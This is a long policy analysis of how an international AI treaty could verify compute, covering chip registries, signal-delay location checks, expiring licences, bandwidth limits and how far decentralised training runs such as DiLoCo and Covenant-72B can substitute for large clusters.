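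1. Both sides watch as technicians load the approved model onto the device in a shared facility.
2. The device encrypts the model with a key that exists only in its own hardware.
3. The two sides record a fingerprint of the encrypted model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model.
4. Inspectors later take the fingerprint of a sample of devices, perhaps including wreckage from a battlefield, and compare it with the record.

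The inspecting side never sees the model itself. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware or facilities that could do all this, and they consider several years an optimistic estimate for developing them.

If inspectors could choose devices at random, they would not have to examine a whole fleet. If 1 per cent of the devices ran an unapproved model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, even in a fleet of a million. However, the owner would have to recall 300 devices or give inspectors access to them, and a few altered weapons might matter more than alterations to 1 per cent of cars.

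A stronger method would permanently bind one model to one device. Appendix K of the same work outlines how a physical unclonable function, an object whose tiny irregularities serve as a cryptographic key, might do this. Manufacturers would wrap the chip in such a material and encrypt the model with its key. A switch would then blow fuses inside the chip so that nobody could install another model. Cutting through the wrapping would destroy the key, and the model with it.

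The wrapping might also deform under ordinary heat or vibration, which would disable an honest owner's device. Permanent binding rules out updates, so a manufacturer that found a dangerous fault in a car's model would have to replace the hardware to fix it. Permanent binding therefore seems a poor choice for most civilian devices, and a rule that allowed updates but required a new fingerprint for each one would be more practical.

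Rules on how an owner uses a device are the hardest to verify. A chip could enforce simple limits, as consumer satellite-navigation receivers do when they shut down above certain speeds or altitudes, but few armed forces would accept a weapon that might shut down in battle. The device could instead keep a log for a neutral body to examine later, perhaps years after a war. During the conflict, the owner would publish only short codes that would let the examiners detect any later change to the log. But some devices operate for months or years at a time and might not have room for a full log.

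### Who answers for the hardware

So far, each piece of hardware has had an owner whom inspectors could question. This may not always be true, which is largely why Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training. In distributed training, inspectors can require the coordinating organisation to list every site and can hold it responsible for any it leaves out. Its duties are much the same however many buildings it uses.

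Decentralised training has no central owner, but it may still have some central control. One server may combine everyone's results, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. A fully peer-to-peer network needs neither. Its members exchange results directly and check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and new members can join without approval. If an inspector switched off one machine, the others would reorganise and carry on.

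When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no training system was fully decentralised. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research still organised the runs, and the leading companies in the field had raised about $145 million between them. Such companies have directors and addresses, so a rule could require whoever coordinates a run to declare it, keep a record of the participants and stop it on request. The rule would fail against a network with no coordinator, which some developers are explicitly trying to build.

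There may be even less to inspect when people only run models. Someone could at least monitor the connections in a network of volunteers, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no shared system through which anyone could observe one person running a downloaded model at home. The only remaining option is to govern the hardware itself, which leads towards rules that apply to a chip wherever it is.

### Exempting small and consumer hardware

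Separate rules can be simple. The lightest is an exemption, under which owners of small amounts of hardware have no duties.

This would leave out relatively little compute if a few large companies owned most of it. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz make a similar point in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They say that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could follow these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of compute. Despite the article's title, this argument concerns distributed training, so it is no reason to worry less about volunteers.

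The ownership figures support the argument only in part. Epoch could not trace about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, about 1.1 million of these are attributed to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Some of those owners may be small, but together their chips have about three times the capacity of Colossus 2. An exemption should therefore apply to owners known to be small, not to everyone whose holdings are unknown.

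Exemption also spares small users cost and intrusion. Baker and colleagues say that leaving out small-scale computing could be seen as an advantage because it limits the scope for government overreach. Hyperdimensional's late-2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that verifying the identity of every data-centre customer would be an enormous burden, so proposals for such checks generally apply only to customers who use a lot of compute.

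Many methods also work badly on a small scale. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programmes would reliably reveal small violations, because few people need to know about them. Suppose each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation. With 500 insiders, the chance that at least one reports it is 99 per cent, but with five it is only 5 per cent. Power meters can also miss a small job, because its power use may fall within their margin of error. Of the six approaches Baker and colleagues describe, only built-in chip security features and devices that intercept traffic between chips might work for small-scale use of a frontier model.

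Exemption is both more necessary and riskier for consumer graphics cards. An agreement that covered all of them would have to account for what Harack and colleagues call a "staggering number of chips", most of them in games consoles and home computers. They think such cards are unlikely to play a key part in creating the largest models, but acknowledge that some of the best are good enough at AI work to need governing.

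Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards equal about 33 H100s. By Rahman's figures, an A100 also has about a third of an H100's speed, so one such card would be roughly as fast as an A100. An agreement that exempted every gaming card but counted every A100 would treat chips of similar speed differently because Nvidia made them for different markets. A warehouse with 10,000 of these cards would be about as fast as 3,300 H100s. If the cards could work together efficiently, they would perform 10^24 operations in less than four days.

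Exempting small quantities would be safer than exempting a type of product. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 48 high-end gaming cards, far more than a household would own, though that number will fall as cards improve. Baker and colleagues warn that today's industrial hardware may become consumer hardware in the future, so they avoid defining large-scale computing in terms of today's best chips.

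Exempting small hardware from inspection would not be safe for every purpose, even if it were safe for limiting training. Harack and colleagues note that a small amount of computing can be enough to modify an existing model, or to use one to help design a biological or cyber weapon. An agreement meant to prevent such uses could not do so by inspecting large clusters alone, so the case for exemption is stronger when the agreement aims only to limit the training of new frontier models.

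### When small sites work together

The main objection to lighter rules is that small data centres also need governing if developers can spread training over distant sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume. Under that assumption, a thousand owners with 15 H100s each, all below the draft treaty's threshold, could together perform 10^24 operations in about 19 hours.

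The proposals make the assumption in order to be robust, but some developers hope to make it true. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of small actors could train capable models if developers could divide the training into parts suited to consumer machines. If this worked well at frontier scale, an exemption would be a serious weakness. Hyperdimensional's essay makes the related point that evaders can learn from a published threshold exactly how small to make each part.

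This objection counts more against exempting small sites than against giving them separate rules, since their duties can differ from those of large sites. It also applies to a single standard, which has to exempt whatever falls below its threshold. However, it does affect how often inspectors should visit. Infrequent visits seem enough for a room with 20 H100s that works alone, but 500 such rooms working together could complete a banned run in 1.2 days, possibly before any inspector arrived. The interval between visits must therefore depend on the combined capacity of the rooms that could work together, as well as on each room's own capacity.

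An owner could qualify for infrequent inspections by proving that the room was isolated. In Appendix I, Harack and colleagues describe a pod with a single, slow connection to the outside world. The connection might have to be limited to about 1 megabit per second to make large training runs about 100 times as difficult, even after expected improvements in technique. That would be enough for sending text, but loading a 100-gigabyte model would take more than nine days, so the owner would need another, supervised way to bring models in. Someone could also replace the slow connection with a fast one, so a sensor would have to monitor it between inspections.

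Owners who could not accept such a connection could instead have their chips keep protected logs and send them to the inspecting body. Inspectors could then compare logs from different sites to find work that was part of the same job. Watching traffic alone would be less reliable. Kryś and colleagues report that the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that evaders could lengthen such intervals to hide the pattern.

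Counting all of one owner's chips together, as Baker and colleagues do, doesn't help if several owners conspire or the hardware is undeclared. Under the pessimistic assumption, separate rules are therefore still possible, but they would have to be stricter than their supporters might wish.

### A sample rulebook

The table is only an illustration, and no author cited here proposes it. It assumes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and uses the draft treaty's estimate of speed, at which N H100-equivalents would reach the limit in about 11,700 ÷ N days.

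| Deployment | Trigger | Method | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster, on one site or several | 1,000 H100-equivalents under one organisation, wherever they are | Chip counts, traffic records, re-running of sampled work, whistleblower programme | Continuous, with resident inspectors |
| Small server room | More than 16 but fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents under one organisation | Chip counts and protected logs, plus either a monitored slow connection or regular transmission of the logs | Two visits in the time the chips would need for a banned run; logs sent daily if there is no slow connection |
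| Container at an undisclosed place | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Inspection in a shared facility, tamper sensors, permission to run approved models only | Continuous reports; new inspection after a repair or loss of contact |
| Edge device | Any capacity, if the type of device is on an agreed list | Supervised installation of an approved model, comparison of fingerprints | At every model update, and each year for a random sample |
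| Volunteers' and consumer hardware | No duty for owners of up to 16 H100-equivalents; the coordinator declares any joint run above 10^22 FLOP | Coordinator's records, re-running of sampled work | Before the run and at intervals during it |

In the table, duties depend on capacity for clusters and on function for edge devices. The last row places the duty on the person who coordinates a run, because the individual owners may each have only a few cards. That rule would have no effect on a network without a coordinator.

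The savings for small server rooms depend on how low the ban is set. Under a ban as strict as MIRI's, a room with 16 chips would be below the trigger, and one with 20 would receive a visit about every 292 days. A university with 500 H100-equivalents would need a visit about every 12 days, which is not a light regime. Under a more moderate ban at 10^25 FLOP, the same university would need a visit only about every 117 days, so separate rules would save it much more.

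The rows can also conflict. An army with 20 containers of 100 H100-equivalents each would have 2,000 in total, enough to count as a large cluster. If the stricter row applied, resident inspectors would need to know where the containers were, so no large military owner could keep their locations secret. If the lighter row applied, a state could avoid resident inspectors by putting most of its compute into containers. A cap on the number of secret containers might work as a compromise, but inspectors would then have to verify that no others existed.

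## The case for rules that follow the chip

The sample rulebook sorts hardware by the place that holds it, so an army's 20 containers fall under two of its rows. The third position instead attaches the duty to each chip, from manufacture to destruction. A chip in a van would have the same register entry, location checks and licence as one in a large hall, so inspectors would rarely have to decide what kind of site they were in.

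Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres. They argue that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in groups of 5,000, so a treaty should not depend on finding secret buildings. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that no state wants to open to inspectors. AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

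Tracking also remains workable if the threshold falls, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, although ten chips are easier to steal in transit than 10,000. If tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach such sites afterwards. If tracking fails, the parties can halt chip production at a few bottlenecks. For example, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

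### A registry of owners and transfers

In a chip registry, the manufacturer enters each chip's unique identifier, owner and location. Every sale requires an update, and the entry closes when someone certifies the chip's destruction. To check the registry, inspectors visit a site, read the identifiers of a random sample of chips and compare them with the entries.

The registry shows who is responsible for a chip and where it should be, but not what it is computing or whether it stayed in place after the inspectors left. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add cameras and jointly monitored exits at sites whose owners might move chips between visits. Those measures suit a building better than a van. For chips in a van, the registry could record the vehicle but no fixed address.

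An identifier is useful only if nobody can transfer it to another chip. The physical unclonable function that might bind a model to a device could also supply the identifier, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this use needs more research.

A basic registry needs no such technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could have one running within a year. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a location registry, five include bandwidth limits, and three include licences in firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. The registry's weak point is the AI chips already sold. Manufacturers sold millions of them before any central registry existed, and some of the owners are unknown. Those chips would enter the registry only if their owners declared them or someone found them.

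### Location checks by signal delay

A location check tests whether a chip is where the registry says it is:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip:

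maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals in glass fibre travel about two-thirds as fast, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The verifier can rely on the smaller figure only if it knows that the signal used fibre all the way, since an owner with a faster radio link could keep the chip farther away.

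With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. Routers and the chip's own processing add to the measured time, which makes the circles larger. To shrink them, the verifier has to estimate and subtract these delays. An uncertainty of 0.1 milliseconds in the round trip still amounts to 15 km at the speed of light, or 10 km through fibre. The check can therefore often identify a country but not a building. Near a border, it may not even identify the country. Johor Bahru in Malaysia, for instance, is separated from Singapore by a strait only about a kilometre wide.

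This imprecision could help with containers at undisclosed sites, because a rival could confirm that a container was still in the country without learning its exact location. An army might still consider 15 km too precise.

The check proves only that something holding the key answered from inside the area. An owner who extracted the key could put it in a decoy that answered from the approved country while the chip worked elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 already has a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against the most capable states.

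Estimates of readiness depend on the expected attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software-based checks as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that a state is trying to cheat, expect readiness to take two to four years. Versions that resist physical tampering still need research.

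Offline hardware cannot respond. The lack of a response might mean that the chip is broken, in storage, on an isolated military network or in a smuggler's warehouse. The rule would have to state how long a chip may go without responding before someone must go and look for it, and that person would again have to rely on the address in the registry.

### Licences that expire unless renewed

A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless it receives a new one. To request one, the chip generates a random number. The regulator signs this number together with an allowance of time or computation, and the chip checks the signature against a public key built into its hardware. The chip then counts down the allowance. At zero it halts or, in one scheme that RAND researchers describe, falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence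 or copying one to another chip. Because a licence is a short file, someone could carry it to a machine with no network connection, which researchers call offline licensing.

One design, by the researcher James Petrie, repeats the check in thousands of small blocks across the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this budget tight, because each block would also need protection against attackers who read secrets from its power use or disturb its voltage to skip the check.

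The allowance determines how much work a chip can do between renewals. On the draft treaty's assumptions about speed, an H100 would use up an allowance of 10^20 operations in about 28 hours. If 10,000 chips received licences of that size at the same time, together they could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run, before any had to renew. The regulator must therefore consider how many licensed chips could work together as well as the size of each licence.

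A licence proves that a chip had permission to run but doesn't show what it ran. In *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that the regulator could renew a licence only after auditors had received evidence that the owner had kept to the rules. They think new firmware might add simple licensing to existing chips. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence, but a version that could resist a state with the chip in its possession is still at the research stage.

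The political objection is harder to answer, since whoever signs the licences can shut down other countries' computers. At present, the United States would probably hold this power. A design could require signatures from several governments, so that none could abuse the system alone. But if every government had to sign, any of them could disable everyone's chips by refusing. Requiring only a majority would avoid this, though a state in the minority could still have its chips disabled. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no detailed design for sharing the authority.

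### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

An interconnect limit applies the idea behind the draft treaty's slow cables to groups of chips, so that connections are fast within each group and slow between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with just enough external bandwidth to receive questions and return answers. Such a limit hinders training more than use, because copies of a model in training have to combine their results, while copies of a finished model can answer users independently.

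*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a study supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the model in training would send about 1.34 terabytes (TB) at every step and receive as much. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 270 gigabytes (GB) per second in total. A group of 72 chips answering users would need about 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second, nearly 200,000 times less. At 1 MB per second, sending one copy's data for a single training step would take more than 15 days.

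They then built a small prototype from two rented machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. They continued training two existing language models and ran finished models that produced text, images and video. To imitate an evader, they also used DiLoCo, a method in which each machine trains alone for many steps, in this test 500, before the machines combine their results.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
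|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB per second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 MB per second on average |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alarm at 1 MB per second and another at 2 GB in an hour. Ordinary training far exceeded both levels, and the DiLoCo run was also detectable from its spikes in data transfer. The permitted uses stayed below 1 MB per second, except for a brief burst when a model was first loaded.

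Detecting DiLoCo is easier than preventing it. The method reduced total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. If the network physically limited traffic to 1 MB per second, 10 TB would take almost four months to send, but 100 GB would take only about 28 hours. The US Commerce Department once sought comments on a much higher limit of 1 GB per second, and every DiLoCo spike in the test would have stayed below it.

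A very low limit causes problems for honest owners. The estimated 1.4 MB per second for 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds the threshold for the first alarm. An image service running at its peak for an hour would send about 2.5 GB and trigger the second alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that the limit should suit the work, so even a rule attached to the hardware would need different settings for different uses.

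Their prototype was also easy to deceive, because the monitoring software ran on machines that the operator controlled. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could escape the first alarm. The limit does not stop training inside one group of chips. It may also fail against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, because most of that work resembles ordinary use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think that engineers could install basic monitoring in a couple of person-weeks, but they recommend it for building confidence within one country. They do not consider the prototype fit for production use.

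*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which appeared three months earlier, classifies limits imposed by external equipment as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative. Only a built-in limit would follow the chip, because an external one stays with the cables. Someone also has to check that the owner has not replaced those cables.

### Old chips and mutual distrust

Chips already sold may lack the features that location checks, licences and built-in bandwidth limits require. Petrie and Aarne propose a general solution called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A small guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and applies agreed rules, while a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The same device could count operations, keep logs or enforce a licence, and the parties could update its rules if enough of them approved.

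In the most secure design, the guarantee processor controls the chip's network connection, so all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the processor. Auditors would then not have to trust the AI chip's own reports. To expose past violations, the enclosure would only need to show signs of tampering. But if the owner had promised to obey a rule in the future, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip when someone broke in.

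Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build such hardware into all leading AI chips. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Fitting a device to existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and one year for production and installation. But technicians can fit it only to chips they can find, and an added device may be easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one.

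Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. A state that buys foreign chips may fear that a location feature also spies on it or lets the maker shut the chips down. The other side may fear that the buyer has found a way to defeat the feature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it implausible that even a state could open and alter thousands of chips one by one. It calls a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture a more serious danger, because the flaw would affect an entire production run. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design so that outsiders can audit it. An audit of the design would not prove that the factory followed it, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties might also test finished chips.

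*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Its main examples are meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in hardware. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years to reach widespread use. If work began in 2027, the mechanisms would be in widespread use between about mid-2032 and 2035. The paper suggests that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes such requirements enforceable, could erode by 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

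The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and the mismatch is only partial. Physical inspections and registries also suit a treaty well, and inspections are possible now. In its first years, a regime that followed the chip would therefore consist mainly of a registry and visits to the locations listed in it. Location would still matter, because visiting scattered chips would cost more.

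### The US chip-security bills

A narrower version of the idea, the Chip Security Act, was close to becoming US law in late 2026. It is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, and the leaders had not yet released the final text.

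The industry's public doubts about feasibility had weakened by then. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of their processors.

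The bill does not necessarily require a new feature in the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad, but both location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before predictable audits. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, something close to a registry, but the bill does not require it to.

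The Chip Security Act covers only some chips, but it treats them the same at every site. According to Congress Docket, the Senate bill defines the covered products by their export-control classes, so a chip has the same status in a data hall or a van. Those classes depend on performance and partly on whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the bill's supporters describe its scope as data-centre-grade graphics processors. The AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill on chip sales to China, explicitly excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", according to the text published by Punchbowl News, so it could exempt a gaming card about as fast as a covered A100.

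The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants instead of tracking hardware. According to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected if their information led to a successful case. The bill went to the House after the Senate passed it, but it is not among the three measures Eastland lists for the defence bill. It rewards reports of illegal exports, so its scope would depend on which chips the export rules cover, not on the kind of site where they end up.

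Neither bill would require tracking of chips that stay in the United States. The March version of the Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not apply to Colossus 2. A treaty with the same rules would track other countries' imported chips while leaving the largest American clusters unregistered.

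## Whether dispersed hardware can do the work of a large cluster

Lighter rules for small sites are safe only if those sites cannot combine to do what the agreement forbids. Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that distance between sites reduces efficiency only slightly. Published experiments support this for about eight data centres, but for thousands of small rooms it so far rests almost entirely on extrapolation.

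### How sites share a training run

In ordinary data-parallel training, every site holds a complete copy of the model and works on different data. At each step, a site calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how its data would change each parameter. The sites average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. No site can start the next step until the slowest one has sent its gradient.

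For a large model, this averaging is impractical over the internet. The gradient of a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 GB at two bytes per parameter, and sending it at 100 megabits per second takes 3.2 hours. If each step took 40 seconds of computing, the chips would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way would take about 5,000 years over a typical household connection.

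Low-communication training makes the exchanges much rarer. DiLoCo, the best-known method, works in cycles:

1. Every site starts with the same shared model.
2. Each site trains its own copy alone for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new copy from the shared model to find its total change.
4. The sites average these changes and use the average to update the shared model. They usually add momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates.
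5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

If sites exchange changes to the model every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of 100. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training.

Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position. Participants stored what they left out and added most of it to later exchanges. The upload averages 0.22 bits per parameter, about 146 times less than a 4-byte number and 73 times less than a 2-byte one. For 72 billion parameters, the upload is about 2 GB, which takes 158 seconds at 100 megabits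 per second.

### Runs over the internet

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative training run over the internet to date. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without approval. Software called a validator tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and selected up to 20 contributions per round, with an average of 17. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

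The table compares this run with three others. Its computation figures are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites, with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
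| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines over the whole run, mostly with consumer cards |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as older models trained in single clusters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 to LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and used almost twice as many tokens. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Consilience scored only 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. Evidently, performing a given number of operations on scattered hardware doesn't guarantee a model of matching quality.

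Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes in each round and spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging their changes, so their chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. A 70-second exchange seems to require faster connections than the 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads that they assume. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 other participants' changes would take about ten minutes. Participants with eight B200s each may well have had data-centre connections, which a server room in an ordinary office might lack.

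The run also used little hardware. By Rahman's figures for chips of that generation, 20 participants with eight B200s each had about 360 H100-equivalents, less than the university cluster of about 500 in the first section. The published settings imply that the run took roughly 80 days. On the draft treaty's assumptions about speed, the same chips would have needed about 18 days. The run took longer mainly because the chips worked much less efficiently than the draft assumes. Waiting for the network explains little of the difference.

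Consumer hardware has achieved less. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes training Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The training run divided the model among the machines instead of giving each one a full copy, so machines with little memory could take part. This weakens the link between a site's memory and the size of the model, which MIRI's memory limit relies on. However, the run averaged only about 7.5 × 10^15 operations per second, which 19 H100s could match at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

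0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it had trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit per second. A model's size alone does not show how much computation went into training it. The company said it had begun retraining the model publicly and would release the weights and checkpoints when it finished, which would allow outsiders to check the claim.

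### Runs across one company's data centres

The most careful comparisons come from Google, whose researchers could train the same model by both methods. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) divided the hardware into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model and sends one of the model's 24 fragments at every step, which spreads the traffic evenly. A central program combines the fragments that arrive without waiting for slow or failed learners.

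A model of 9 billion parameters trained with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. The method worked less well with more learners. For a model of 2 billion parameters, going from eight learners to 16 hardly changed the text score but lowered the image score from 37.6 to 33.6. The researchers expect larger models and more data to reduce this loss.

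Douillard and colleagues also trained a model of 12 billion parameters with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as when all the learners were in one data centre, whereas ordinary training across the same regions was more than ten times slower. They call the comparison with ordinary training somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve extra network capacity and they had not.

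In simulations of a model with 5 billion parameters trained across eight data centres, with steps of five seconds, ordinary training needs 37 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.59 gigabits per second, or 0.15 if the sites compress each number to 4 bits. In a test, compression to 4 bits raised the model's error by 0.09 per cent, but compression to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent. Covenant-72B could be trained with 2 bits because its training method sent only the largest changes and kept a record of the rest.

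The method also makes a run harder to interrupt. If one learner fails, the others continue, and the failed one can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight learners kept the equivalent of 88 per cent of the hardware doing useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training. The researchers used only thousands of physical chips. They also added learners temporarily when spare hardware became available, and combined different types of chip in the same run. The list of sites in a run could therefore change from week to week.

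### What each additional site costs

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues measured how DiLoCo's results depend on the number of model copies. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight copies, which exchanged changes every 30 steps. With eight copies, the final error was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the largest in this series.

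Even a 1.1 per cent gap in error matters, because error falls slowly as models grow. By the study's formula for ordinary training, lowering the error by that much takes about a quarter more compute. The gap also did not keep shrinking in the study's two larger tests. With four copies, it rose from 0.18 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 0.29 per cent at 10 billion.

Charles and colleagues summarise their main results in a formula, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies:

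error ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

From this study, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites divides it by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Applying the formula directly gives factors of about 1.6 for eight sites and almost nine for 10,000. The small difference at eight sites grows because 10,000 is far beyond the eight copies the study tested.

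The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. The penalty for eight copies shrank as models grew from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, so the penalty for a frontier model might be less than sixfold. But thousands of sites might bring difficulties that don't appear with eight. The largest controlled comparison in the two Google studies used a model of 5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B took about 16 times as many, but no matching model was trained in a single cluster for comparison.

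### Distance from the frontier and from legal limits

The significance of these runs for a treaty depends on where it sets its limits:

| Limit or model | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: approval and monitoring begin | 10^22 | 48 times smaller |
| Draft treaty: ban | 10^24 | 2.1 times larger |
| EU AI Act: duties for models with systemic risk | 10^25 | 21 times larger |
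| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 210 times larger |
| Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | About 1,000 times larger |

The last row follows from Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train models such as Grok 4. Since 2020, the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

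Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible but unlikely this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble so much hardware. A network that matched the peak speed of the volunteer project Folding@home could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, more than the EU threshold but less than California's. A network that cost as much as Bitcoin's computers, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27. These comparisons suggest that networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

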